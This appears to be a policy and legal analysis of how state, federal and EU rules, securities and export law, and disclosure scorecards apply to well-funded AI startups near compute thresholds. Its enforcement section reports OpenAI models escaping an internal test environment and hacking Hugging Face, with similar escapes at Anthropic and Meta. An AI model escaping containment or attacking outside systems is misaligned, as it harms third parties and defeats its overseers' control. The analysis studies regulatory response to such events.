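Selling in Europe changes the startup's position more than any of this. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The example model took twenty times that. The rule covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or how much revenue it has. A startup that spent $30 million renting chips would have the same basic duties as Google.

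Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the startup has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, a developer can know this before training ends because it allocates compute in advance. The startup may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can disagree. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has reported it. The startup then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It also has to keep technical documents for the Commission that include the computing power used for training, a figure no American state requires.

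The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a startup with no turnover, the limit is €15 million, a little under 2% of the money in the example. That limit applies to companies with turnover of up to €500 million, which are almost exactly the companies that the American states leave out.

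The Act gives small firms less relief than its publicity suggests. Article 99 limits their fines to the lower of two maximum amounts, but this doesn't apply to fines for general-purpose models. The EU counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million, so a company with 43 employees, no sales and a billion dollars in the bank can qualify. Such a firm may use simplified ways of complying under the 2025 industry code of practice, and the Commission must keep any fines proportionate. The changes the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay rules for high-risk uses of AI and extend small-firm relief to somewhat larger companies, leaving the 10^25 presumption unchanged.

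The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This may be worse than a fine, because a startup with one product could lose its European business. The Commission can start with a model that is already on sale, without finding any chips, by asking for documents and demanding access to test the model. The model's abilities would attract attention, and splitting the training run over several sites would not hide them. Lying to the Commission would be a separate ground for a fine.

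| Situation | California | New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion raised, no revenue, model released in the US only | Short report and incident reports, no specific fine | The same, with 72 hours for incidents | Nothing |
| Revenue passes $500 million | Full framework, up to $1 million per violation | Framework and ownership filing, plus audits in Illinois; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing unless it sells there |
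| Model never released | Incident reports only | Incident reports only | Usually nothing |
| Model sold in the EU | No change | No change | Notification, testing and documents; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Owner's other companies earn over $500 million | Treated as a large developer | Treated as a large developer | No change to the basic duties |

("Usually nothing" allows for a passage in the Act's preamble under which models with systemic risk may have duties even when the developer only uses them internally.)

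### The federal government

No federal law requires the startup to report its training run. A 2023 executive order would have required it, but President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed rule. The order had no revenue test and covered planned runs as well as finished ones, so the startup would have had to report before it began training. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law under which wilfully refusing to comply can bring up to a year in prison. McDermott notes that the states later adopted the order's 10^26 threshold.

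Federal policy now relies on agreements with the largest companies. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In the autumn, leading developers agreed to separate nonbinding commitments on internal oversight and independent audits (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Neither the framework nor the commitments impose obligations on startups.

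The government can still act against a single developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

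Export controls have no revenue or FLOP threshold, and Commerce can impose them on a single company by letter. Anthropic had other models to sell during those nineteen days, but a startup might have had none. It would also have fewer lawyers in Washington and less influence over the officials deciding its case. The episode is weak evidence of how Commerce would treat a startup, because officials may never notice a small company or may not care what its models can do. But it is the clearest example of the risk to a developer without state protection. A company that feared such an order might well keep a strong model private. Spreading the training over several sites would give it little protection, because Commerce acted against models already on the market.

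### Enforcement so far

The first serious test of California's SB 53 came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered a disclosure under the law. OpenAI itself revealed the hack. According to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state held that the hack fell below the reporting threshold. No one had died, and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

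A startup whose model did the same thing would have had no duty to tell the state either. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, and was the first major lab to ask for changes, according to Constantin. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. If the change applied to every frontier developer, startups in this tier would have duties months before they had anything to release.

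State attorneys general acted without waiting for a new law. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena of OpenAI in August, after joining other states in a letter to the company. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said that developers whose models carry out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable" (quoted in Duball). By then OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations.

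Bonta's office says its wider aim is to monitor the industry's compliance with California laws in general, not only SB 53. The state's computer crime and consumer protection laws have no $500 million threshold, and the victim of a hack can sue a small company as easily as a large one. Lying to investors about a training run would also bring in securities law. A startup's legal exposure therefore depends much more on whether its model harms somebody than on whether it published its transparency report.

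All the known targets of investigation are very large companies, though. Bonta told a conference that his team was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). An attorney general with limited staff will naturally start with the companies whose models millions of people use, and OpenAI had already disclosed the facts in its case. The investigations give little evidence of whether any office could discover an undeclared training run at a company nobody was watching.

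The same affair exposed a limit in the whistleblower rules. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had been its contact with outside auditors, for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. The company maintains that they mishandled sensitive information. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators or journalists. A startup employee who discovered a hidden run and told a reporter would need some other source of protection.

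### Should startups be exempt?

California's legislature wrote in the bill that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented the proposal as a requirement for the largest AI companies. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported the bill.

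There are good arguments for light regulation. Rules written for today's models go out of date quickly, which is partly why the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point. Startups also have few people to spare. The five extra staff in The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs would be more than a tenth of the workforce at a company of 43. If a safety framework is mostly paperwork, a young company's investors will tell it, correctly, that it would do better to spend that time on research.

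Critics can also cite the bill itself, in which the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) argues that industry lobbying weakened the bill. Pho reports that Wiener himself thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter proposal, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

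The disagreement depends largely on what revenue is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure ability to pay, it is a poor guide at this scale, because the compute threshold already excludes nearly everyone who is short of money. A company that can spend $540 million on chips can easily pay for testing and documents. Revenue is not a much better measure of danger. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than half as much compute as the example model, so a startup of this kind would not obviously be "behind the frontier", though it might be if its methods were poor. Revenue does roughly measure how many people use a model, which is reasonable to care about when the main worry is misuse by customers. It matters less for theft or loss of control, since a model can be stolen even if the startup has no customers.

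Legislatures can use tests other than revenue. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The example startup's spending is five times that threshold. New York replaced the spending test with California's revenue line in 2026, before the act took effect. Spending is harder to verify than revenue because the figure comes from the developer's books, whereas tax authorities and auditors already check revenue. But a startup's cloud invoices and investor reports would make the spending hard to disguise for long.

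California may reconsider the question soon, because its Department of Technology has to review the definition of "large frontier developer", which is meant to cover "well-resourced frontier developers". A startup with a billion dollars is well resourced in the ordinary sense. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Ziosi and co-authors (2026), lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. If the department recommended counting money raised or spent, and the legislature agreed, the startups in this tier would become large developers and face the $1 million fines.

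## Enforcement records: investor fraud, chip diversion and permit cases

A startup that does not report a training run faces little risk under the state AI laws, but older laws carry prison terms for American founders who lie to investors and for traders who smuggle chips to China. People still commit both crimes. Elon Musk's xAI ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits for more than a year and had paid no penalty in court by the end of October 2026. Fines have deterred very little in these cases, and most of the founders prosecutors charged with fraud had already run out of money.

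### When silence becomes fraud

The main American rule against deceiving investors is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. It applies to the sale of any security, so it protects a venture fund that buys shares in a startup as well as a member of the public who buys shares on an exchange. It forbids schemes to defraud, false statements about material facts, and omissions of material facts that make the seller's other statements misleading.

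A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The SEC has to show that the seller knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Investors who sue for damages must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine for a wilful violation. Prosecutors usually add a wire fraud charge, which also carries up to 20 years.

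In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence violates Rule 10b-5(b), the securities fraud rule's ban on misleading statements, only if the silence turns something the company did say into a half-truth.

A startup can hardly raise money without saying something about its legal position. Many American startups begin with model contracts published by the National Venture Capital Association. In the model share purchase agreement, the company states that it is not violating any federal or state law in a way that would have a "material adverse effect" on the business. In a second clause, it states that the agreement does not misrepresent a material fact or omit one needed to keep the agreement from being misleading. The company lists any exceptions in an attached disclosure schedule.

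The San Francisco startup from the discussion of the statutes, which has raised $1 billion and has no revenue, would face no specific fine for skipping California's short transparency report. Few investors would call that a material adverse effect, so the founder could probably sign the standard contract honestly.

Selling the model in Europe without notifying the European Commission is more serious, because the Commission could order the startup to withdraw it. The model contract's promise about federal and state law doesn't cover European rules, but a founder who told investors about expected European sales without mentioning the unreported training run would still be telling a half-truth about a material fact.

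The startup would find it harder to hide its spending on the run than the breach itself. Renting chips took more than half of the money it had raised, and large investors normally receive regular accounts and may inspect the books. A founder who disguised that spending would commit fraud, whatever the AI laws required.

An investor who knows about the unreported run has not been defrauded, however. Rule 10b-5 protects people who buy shares, not the public, so a founder could comply with securities law by listing the breach in the disclosure schedule. Every fund's partners and lawyers would then know about the breach.

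The company makes these promises when it sells shares, so if it breaks a reporting rule a month later, it has not yet lied to anyone. It would have to repeat the promises at the next funding round, and usually before each later payment if investors pay in stages. A startup that received all its money at once could go two years without repeating them.

### Founders who lied to investors

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any online store. On 9 April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York accused him of lying about the technology to raise about $42 million, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025). Morris (2025) reported for Fortune that workers in the Philippines and Romania had been filling in the orders by hand. The indictment put the share of orders the software handled at "effectively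 zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*.

In 2022, almost three years before the charges, The Information published an investigation into Nate's human workers. By the time of the charges, the company had run out of money and sold its assets, and its investors had lost nearly all of their investment. Debevoise & Plimpton's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) takes the case as a sign that both agencies will keep pursuing founders under the Trump administration.

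In November 2024, prosecutors charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, whose startup AllHere had built a chatbot for Los Angeles schools, with securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft (US Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024)). They allege that she took nearly $10 million from investors after claiming $3.7 million in annual revenue, when the real figure was about $11,000. AllHere had furloughed most of its staff five months before the charges. According to the SEC, the founder of Joonko, an AI recruitment startup that raised at least $21 million, admitted to faking bank statements when an investor confronted her in 2023.

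In September 2026, federal agents arrested the head of a tax-compliance startup over an alleged $13.3 million investor fraud. Law360's *Defunct Tax Startup CEO Charged In $13.3M Investor Fraud* reports that she allegedly lied about her credentials and her company's revenue. The company, which had closed before the arrest, was not an AI developer.

Founders convicted of fraud can receive long prison sentences, but well-connected ones may serve no time. Charlie Javice received about seven years in September 2025 for using an invented customer list to sell the student-aid startup Frank to JPMorgan for $175 million. JPMorgan discovered the fraud by emailing some of the customers on the list. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, who had received four years for lying to investors in the truck company Nikola, and commuted the sentence of Carlos Watson of Ozy Media, who had received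 almost ten.

All of these founders lied about something investors could eventually check, such as customers or revenue. A startup that hid a successful training run would have a working model and perhaps a rising valuation, so its investors would have no losses to investigate and would probably not sue. The SEC could still act without a loss, but someone would have to tell it about the run.

Uber is a closer comparison because it hid a data breach that state laws required it to report. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of its users and drivers. Uber, then a private company with billions in venture funding, paid the hackers $100,000 and did not notify the people affected. The theft became public in November 2017, after the board had ordered an outside inquiry into the security team and a new chief executive had taken over.

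Uber paid the states $148 million over a data breach it had concealed. A jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation, and he received three years' probation. He faced that charge mainly because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach when he concealed this one. A startup that nobody is investigating would run less risk of the same charge, but new managers or a buyer's lawyers could still discover what it had hidden.

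### Smuggled chips

The United States bans exports of advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and breaking the export law carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Small firms have taken the risk anyway because the profits are large.

Hao Global, a small company in Houston, and its owner Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a firm near Los Angeles, over shipments worth tens of millions of dollars. One clue was a $28 million invoice naming a customer in Singapore. An American export officer there found no such company at the address and could not confirm that the chips had arrived.

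The sums involved grew in 2026. In early October, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reported the arrest of another small-company owner over $300 million of Nvidia servers. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the scheme's "central figure" and that he is the first known Nvidia worker to face such charges.

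These quantities are large enough for a threshold-scale run. The 130 servers would normally hold 1,040 chips, which could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about five months at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with its V3 model. Officials therefore cannot assume they know where every cluster of this size is.

Federal smuggling cases probably catch only a small part of the trade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At about $41,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, the $300 million case involves roughly 7,300 chips, or 5% of that median. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 and notes that the agency policing exports has only a fraction of the money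 involved in the trade. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published slightly later in EconoTimes, adds a fifth.

Some chip transfers may not be crimes, and so would never appear in a court file. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation of American companies with Chinese owners that obtained Nvidia's chips. Some of these companies then leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia. American officials have also reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026).

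People charged with illegally exporting chips can lose jobs in AI even before a trial. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged Brian Raymond, the head of a small Alabama hardware firm, and three others over exports that included 400 older Nvidia chips. Corvex, an AI cloud company that had been about to make Raymond its chief technology officer, withdrew the offer within days.

### The argument over DeepSeek's chips

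DeepSeek is the best-known developer accused of hiding its hardware. It reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell there. SemiAnalysis also estimated a total of about 50,000 chips, but thought many of them were models that Nvidia had sold legally.

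Those figures are compatible, because DeepSeek gave the size of one run and its critics were estimating everything it owned. The legal question is whether any of the chips were contraband. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s despite the ban. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the idea far-fetched. Another American official made much the same accusation to Reuters in February 2026.

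DeepSeek did not answer reporters' questions about the smuggling claims. In September 2025, in material accompanying a paper in Nature, it wrote that the final stage of training its R1 model took 512 H800s and cost $294,000. It also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older chip under the same export ban, and had used them for early experiments.

Neither American official published evidence, so outsiders still can't tell who is right. DeepSeek is famous, and American intelligence agencies have good reason to study it, yet its chip count is still in dispute. A state regulator would therefore struggle to establish how much compute an obscure startup had used without seeing the startup's records.

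### Turbines without permits

xAI is now too large for this tier, but it is the best-documented case of a rich private developer that did not wait for a permit. In 2024 it turned an old factory in Memphis into its first large data centre, Colossus 1, and brought in gas turbines on trailers to power it. In a letter to Musk, Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, counts at least 16 turbines there by 12 June 2024 and 35 in the end. The county health department said that they needed no permit. xAI applied for one in January 2025, covering only 15 turbines, and received it that July.

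The company then did the same thing on a larger scale across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. An xAI vice president wrote to the state's environmental regulator on 25 July 2025, and four days later the regulator replied that the turbines were exempt. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. In August xAI's consultant told the regulator that xAI planned to install 16 turbines. There were 27 by January 2026 and at least 60 by June, with a combined capacity of about 1,445 megawatts. Pallone ranks the site among the largest gas plants in the country.

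The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. According to its *Complaint* (2026), a nurse living less than a mile from the turbines wore earplugs to sleep because of the noise. The NAACP also had photographs taken from a light aircraft, and thermal images showing that at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site were running on 31 October 2025. The rest of its evidence came from satellite images and the consultant's emails to the regulator.

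In May 2026 the NAACP asked the court for an urgent order to stop xAI's gas plant, thinking it had 33 turbines. The regulator then confirmed that there were 46 (Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*). The NAACP says each turbine is more than 100 feet long and weighs 200,000 pounds (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*, 2026). A thousand rented chips in an ordinary data centre would be far harder to count.

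In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency contradicted local regulators by stating in a new rule that portable turbines count as stationary sources of pollution, which need permits. But in June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, partly because xAI's chatbot Grok supports military operations. The court refused on 19 October (Earthjustice (2026), *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*). Eleven days later, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own attempt to end the case. She ruled that the turbines did not qualify as mobile sources and that the Mississippi regulator's opinion did not bind the court (Stan (2026), *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

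The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treats the whole plant as one violation that began on 1 August 2025, the maximum had reached about $57 million by the date of Brown's ruling. If it counts 27 turbines separately, the daily maximum would rise to about $3.4 million.

Waiting for a permit could have cost xAI more than the daily fine. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s, which would rent for about $8 million a day at the current median price. The Memphis permit took six months, and leaving the chips idle for that long would have wasted almost $1.5 billion. This is an upper limit, because the grid could have powered some of the chips, but it shows why a daily fine of this size would not persuade a company in a hurry to wait.

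An order to shut down the plant worries xAI much more. In August it told the court that Grok "would largely cease to function" without the Southaven turbines, according to Benzinga (2026). Residents have also proposed a class action over the noise, saying it has lowered their home values (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). For a startup with one model, the nearest equivalent to a shutdown order would be a European order to withdraw that model.

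### Breaches that leave no case

Court files contain only the breaches that somebody noticed and a prosecutor or plaintiff thought worth pursuing. In the fraud cases, investors had lost money, and the turbines had people living nearby. An unreported training run has no obvious victim unless the model later causes harm, so the lack of cases about such runs is very weak evidence of how many there have been.

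The motives also differ. Founders who faked revenue needed money to keep their companies alive, smugglers made large profits, and xAI saved months. A startup that hides a training run today gains almost nothing, so it would probably be less willing to take the risk than these cases suggest. The cases would be a better guide if large runs were banned.

### Investors' money and personal fortunes

Someone who pays for a training run out of their own fortune has no investors to mislead. Rule 10b-5 doesn't apply if they sell no shares, and no fund's lawyers examine their contracts or accounts. A secret run could be known only to the owner, a few engineers and the suppliers. A startup founder with outside investors has to make formal statements about the business every few years, and the board can dismiss them for lying. Uber's large investors forced out its founder, Travis Kalanick, in June 2017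 after a series of scandals, before the data theft became public.

Investors sometimes accept rule-breaking, though, if they know about it. When SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business, and in the same filing it disclosed plans to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines (The Decoder). American law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so also protects them from later lawsuits, as Wang (2026) explains for Reuters. xAI could use this protection because the turbines were already public knowledge. A startup that wanted to keep a training run secret could warn its investors only in private, and would have to trust them all to keep quiet.

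A wealthy individual who trains a model in their own name instead of through a company also puts their personal assets at risk from any fine or lawsuit. Many wealthy people borrow against their shares, and lying to a federally insured bank to get a loan carries up to 30 years in prison, more than securities fraud does. A regulator can also put pressure on the rest of their business. After Musk tweeted in 2018 that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private, the SEC sued him. He and Tesla paid $20 million each, and he had to step down as chairman for three years.

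Owning other companies can also protect a developer. The Justice Department would have had much less reason to defend xAI's turbines if Grok had not been useful to the military. By Pallone's account, Musk has since spent around $1 billion of his own money on a company with one of the world's largest fleets of mobile turbines, so he evidently does not expect the lawsuits to end the practice. Most founders of startups in this tier lack political connections and wealth outside their own company, so an investigation that a billionaire could easily withstand could prevent them from raising their next funding round.

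## Disclosure records: what startups publish and how well they keep secrets

Startups near the compute thresholds publish less about safety than the leading labs do, and there is little sign that they have lost customers or money as a result. They are more open about compute. Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have both revealed enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their first large training runs, and both probably crossed the European threshold. Safe Superintelligence reveals almost nothing, though its chip supplier is publicly known.

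### Promises made and kept

Sixteen companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, and to set thresholds for risks they would not accept. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later joined, the most recent in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

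METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published safety policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Among the signers, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and seven of the ten established technology companies had published one. Of the seven other startups, only Cohere and Magic had. Inflection and 01.AI had a reason not to, since both had stopped training very large models, but MiniMax, Mistral and Zhipu AI were still training them.

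A small company can write such a policy. Magic had about two dozen people in 2024, when it promised to add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on a public coding benchmark. Outsiders can't easily check whether it kept that promise.

A different group of companies signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Mistral, Cohere and the German startup Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Magic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI are not on the list. This is not a breach, but companies that do not sign have to show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

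Mistral signed both documents but still had no public safety framework in the summer of 2026. It may have a private one. Under the code, companies whose models pose systemic risk give their frameworks to the Commission and publish a summary only if that helps reduce the risk. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift toward private disclosure in both voluntary commitments and recent laws.

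### What three neolabs have revealed

Safe Superintelligence's website is a few paragraphs long. On it, the company promises to advance its models' abilities quickly while keeping safety ahead. It has released no model, so it has had no reason to publish a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's uses, tests and limits.

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) presents it as a general-purpose model that anyone can download and adapt. Nvidia's documentation of the model for its own customers lists the pre-release tests, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, deception and loss of control. Testers also tried versions that refused fewer requests, to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines commits to releasing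 models in stages and working with safety researchers, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, was not impressed by the paperwork. Willison, a programmer who reviews new models, found the card much shorter than those of other American labs and the document about training data nearly empty. But the same post gives the two numbers that matter for the thresholds. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 45 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

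C = 6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is just above the European threshold and about a ninth of the American one, before counting any reinforcement learning. According to Thinking Machines' *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), the company put Inkling on the EU market on the day of its release and named a European representative. The company was probably not trying to escape the Commission's notice, since it published the figures that put it above the European threshold.

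Reflection AI was less exact. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reports that the company trained Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters, over two months on several thousand high-end chips. If it used 4,000 Nvidia B300-generation chips, they could have performed about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. They would have performed about 1.5 × 10^25 at the share of peak speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, or 3.7 × 10^25 at 40% of peak. Even at 40%, reaching the American threshold in two months would have taken more than 10,000 such chips.

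Both models therefore probably fall between the two thresholds, so SB 53 would not have required a report on either. Reflection AI seems to expect closer scrutiny anyway. In a job advertisement, *Product Policy Lead*, the company sought someone to set its transparency standards and release rules so that it could "earn trust" and grow "without regulatory holdout".

### The scorecards

Two groups of researchers grade AI companies on what they disclose and how carefully they behave. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the resources that went into a model, the model itself and its use after release. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

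The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had made some questions harder. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Mistral fell 37 points to 18 and scored zero on the questions about data, compute and other inputs.

Only IBM and Writer, a startup that sells models to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. Neither is close to a threshold. Writer spent about $6 million on compute, which would buy roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP at the price estimated earlier. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, disclosed 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that the companies whose models probably took the most compute were the least open about it.

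IBM also published a rare breakdown of costs. It spent $10 million on one small model, including $2 million on the final pre-training run. That share, one fifth, is close to the quarter assumed earlier for a neolab, though a model this small is weak evidence of how costs divide for a large one.

The other scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure". Anthropic came first with a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last, with an F in five of the six areas and a D- in the other. The reviewers' first recommendation to Mistral was to publish a full safety framework.

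| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety policy by December 2025 | EU code | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | 18 | F |
| Cohere | Signed | Yes | Signed | Declined to take part | Not graded |
| Magic | Signed | Yes | Not signed | Not scored | Not graded |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not signed | No | Not signed | Not scored | Not graded |
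| Thinking Machines | Not signed | No | Not signed | Not scored | Not graded |
| Reflection AI | Not signed | No | Not signed | Not scored | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | Not signed | 32 | F |
| xAI (above the tier) | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only | 14 | F |

The gaps in the table mostly result from how the researchers choose companies. Wan and colleagues leave out any developer that released no model during the year, so a company that trains in secret and releases nothing cannot get a bad score. The Future of Life Institute focuses on the most prominent developers. A startup in this tier can easily avoid both scorecards by staying small or quiet.

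### What silence can mean

A startup that publishes nothing may not be required to publish anything. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), California reserves its most significant duties for companies with far more revenue than most neolabs have, and Safe Superintelligence has released no model to report on.

The startup may also have reported privately to the European Commission or a government customer, or it may be hiding something. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. AI21's missing figure in 2025 could mean that the company was hiding a larger model, but more likely nobody thought the figure was worth compiling.

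OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the inputs to their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies don't disclose their compute because they see it as a competitive advantage. As long as that is normal, a startup with an undeclared run can give the same excuse without standing out.

Open weights limit how much a startup can hide. Anyone who downloads Inkling can count its parameters, and then needs only the amount of training data to estimate the training compute. A developer could lie about the amount of data, but if a strong model had supposedly trained on very little, competitors would want to know how it was done. Outsiders can learn much less about a model that customers can reach only through an interface.

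### Whether a bad reputation costs anything

Some evidence suggests that customers reward openness. The three highest scorers in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses. The index's four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points for disclosing their inputs as the others did. AI21 raised its score from 25 to 66 in two years. But four companies are a small sample, and their models are also smaller, so they have less to protect. One company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

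The pressure also works only on companies that are willing to respond. Of the companies that Wan and colleagues contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% agreed in 2025.

Low safety grades do not seem to drive away users. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) made the most popular open models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Their safety grades were F and D-. The models are cheap and good, which probably matters more to programmers than a missing safety framework.

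xAI's experience suggests that even real scandals do only temporary damage if a company has enough money. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Wired reported that the agency that buys software for the US government then dropped a plan to offer Grok to federal workers. Within days, though, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and the purchasing agency signed its own agreement that September. In January 2026 xAI raised $20 billion while governments were protesting about sexualised images that Grok had made of real people.

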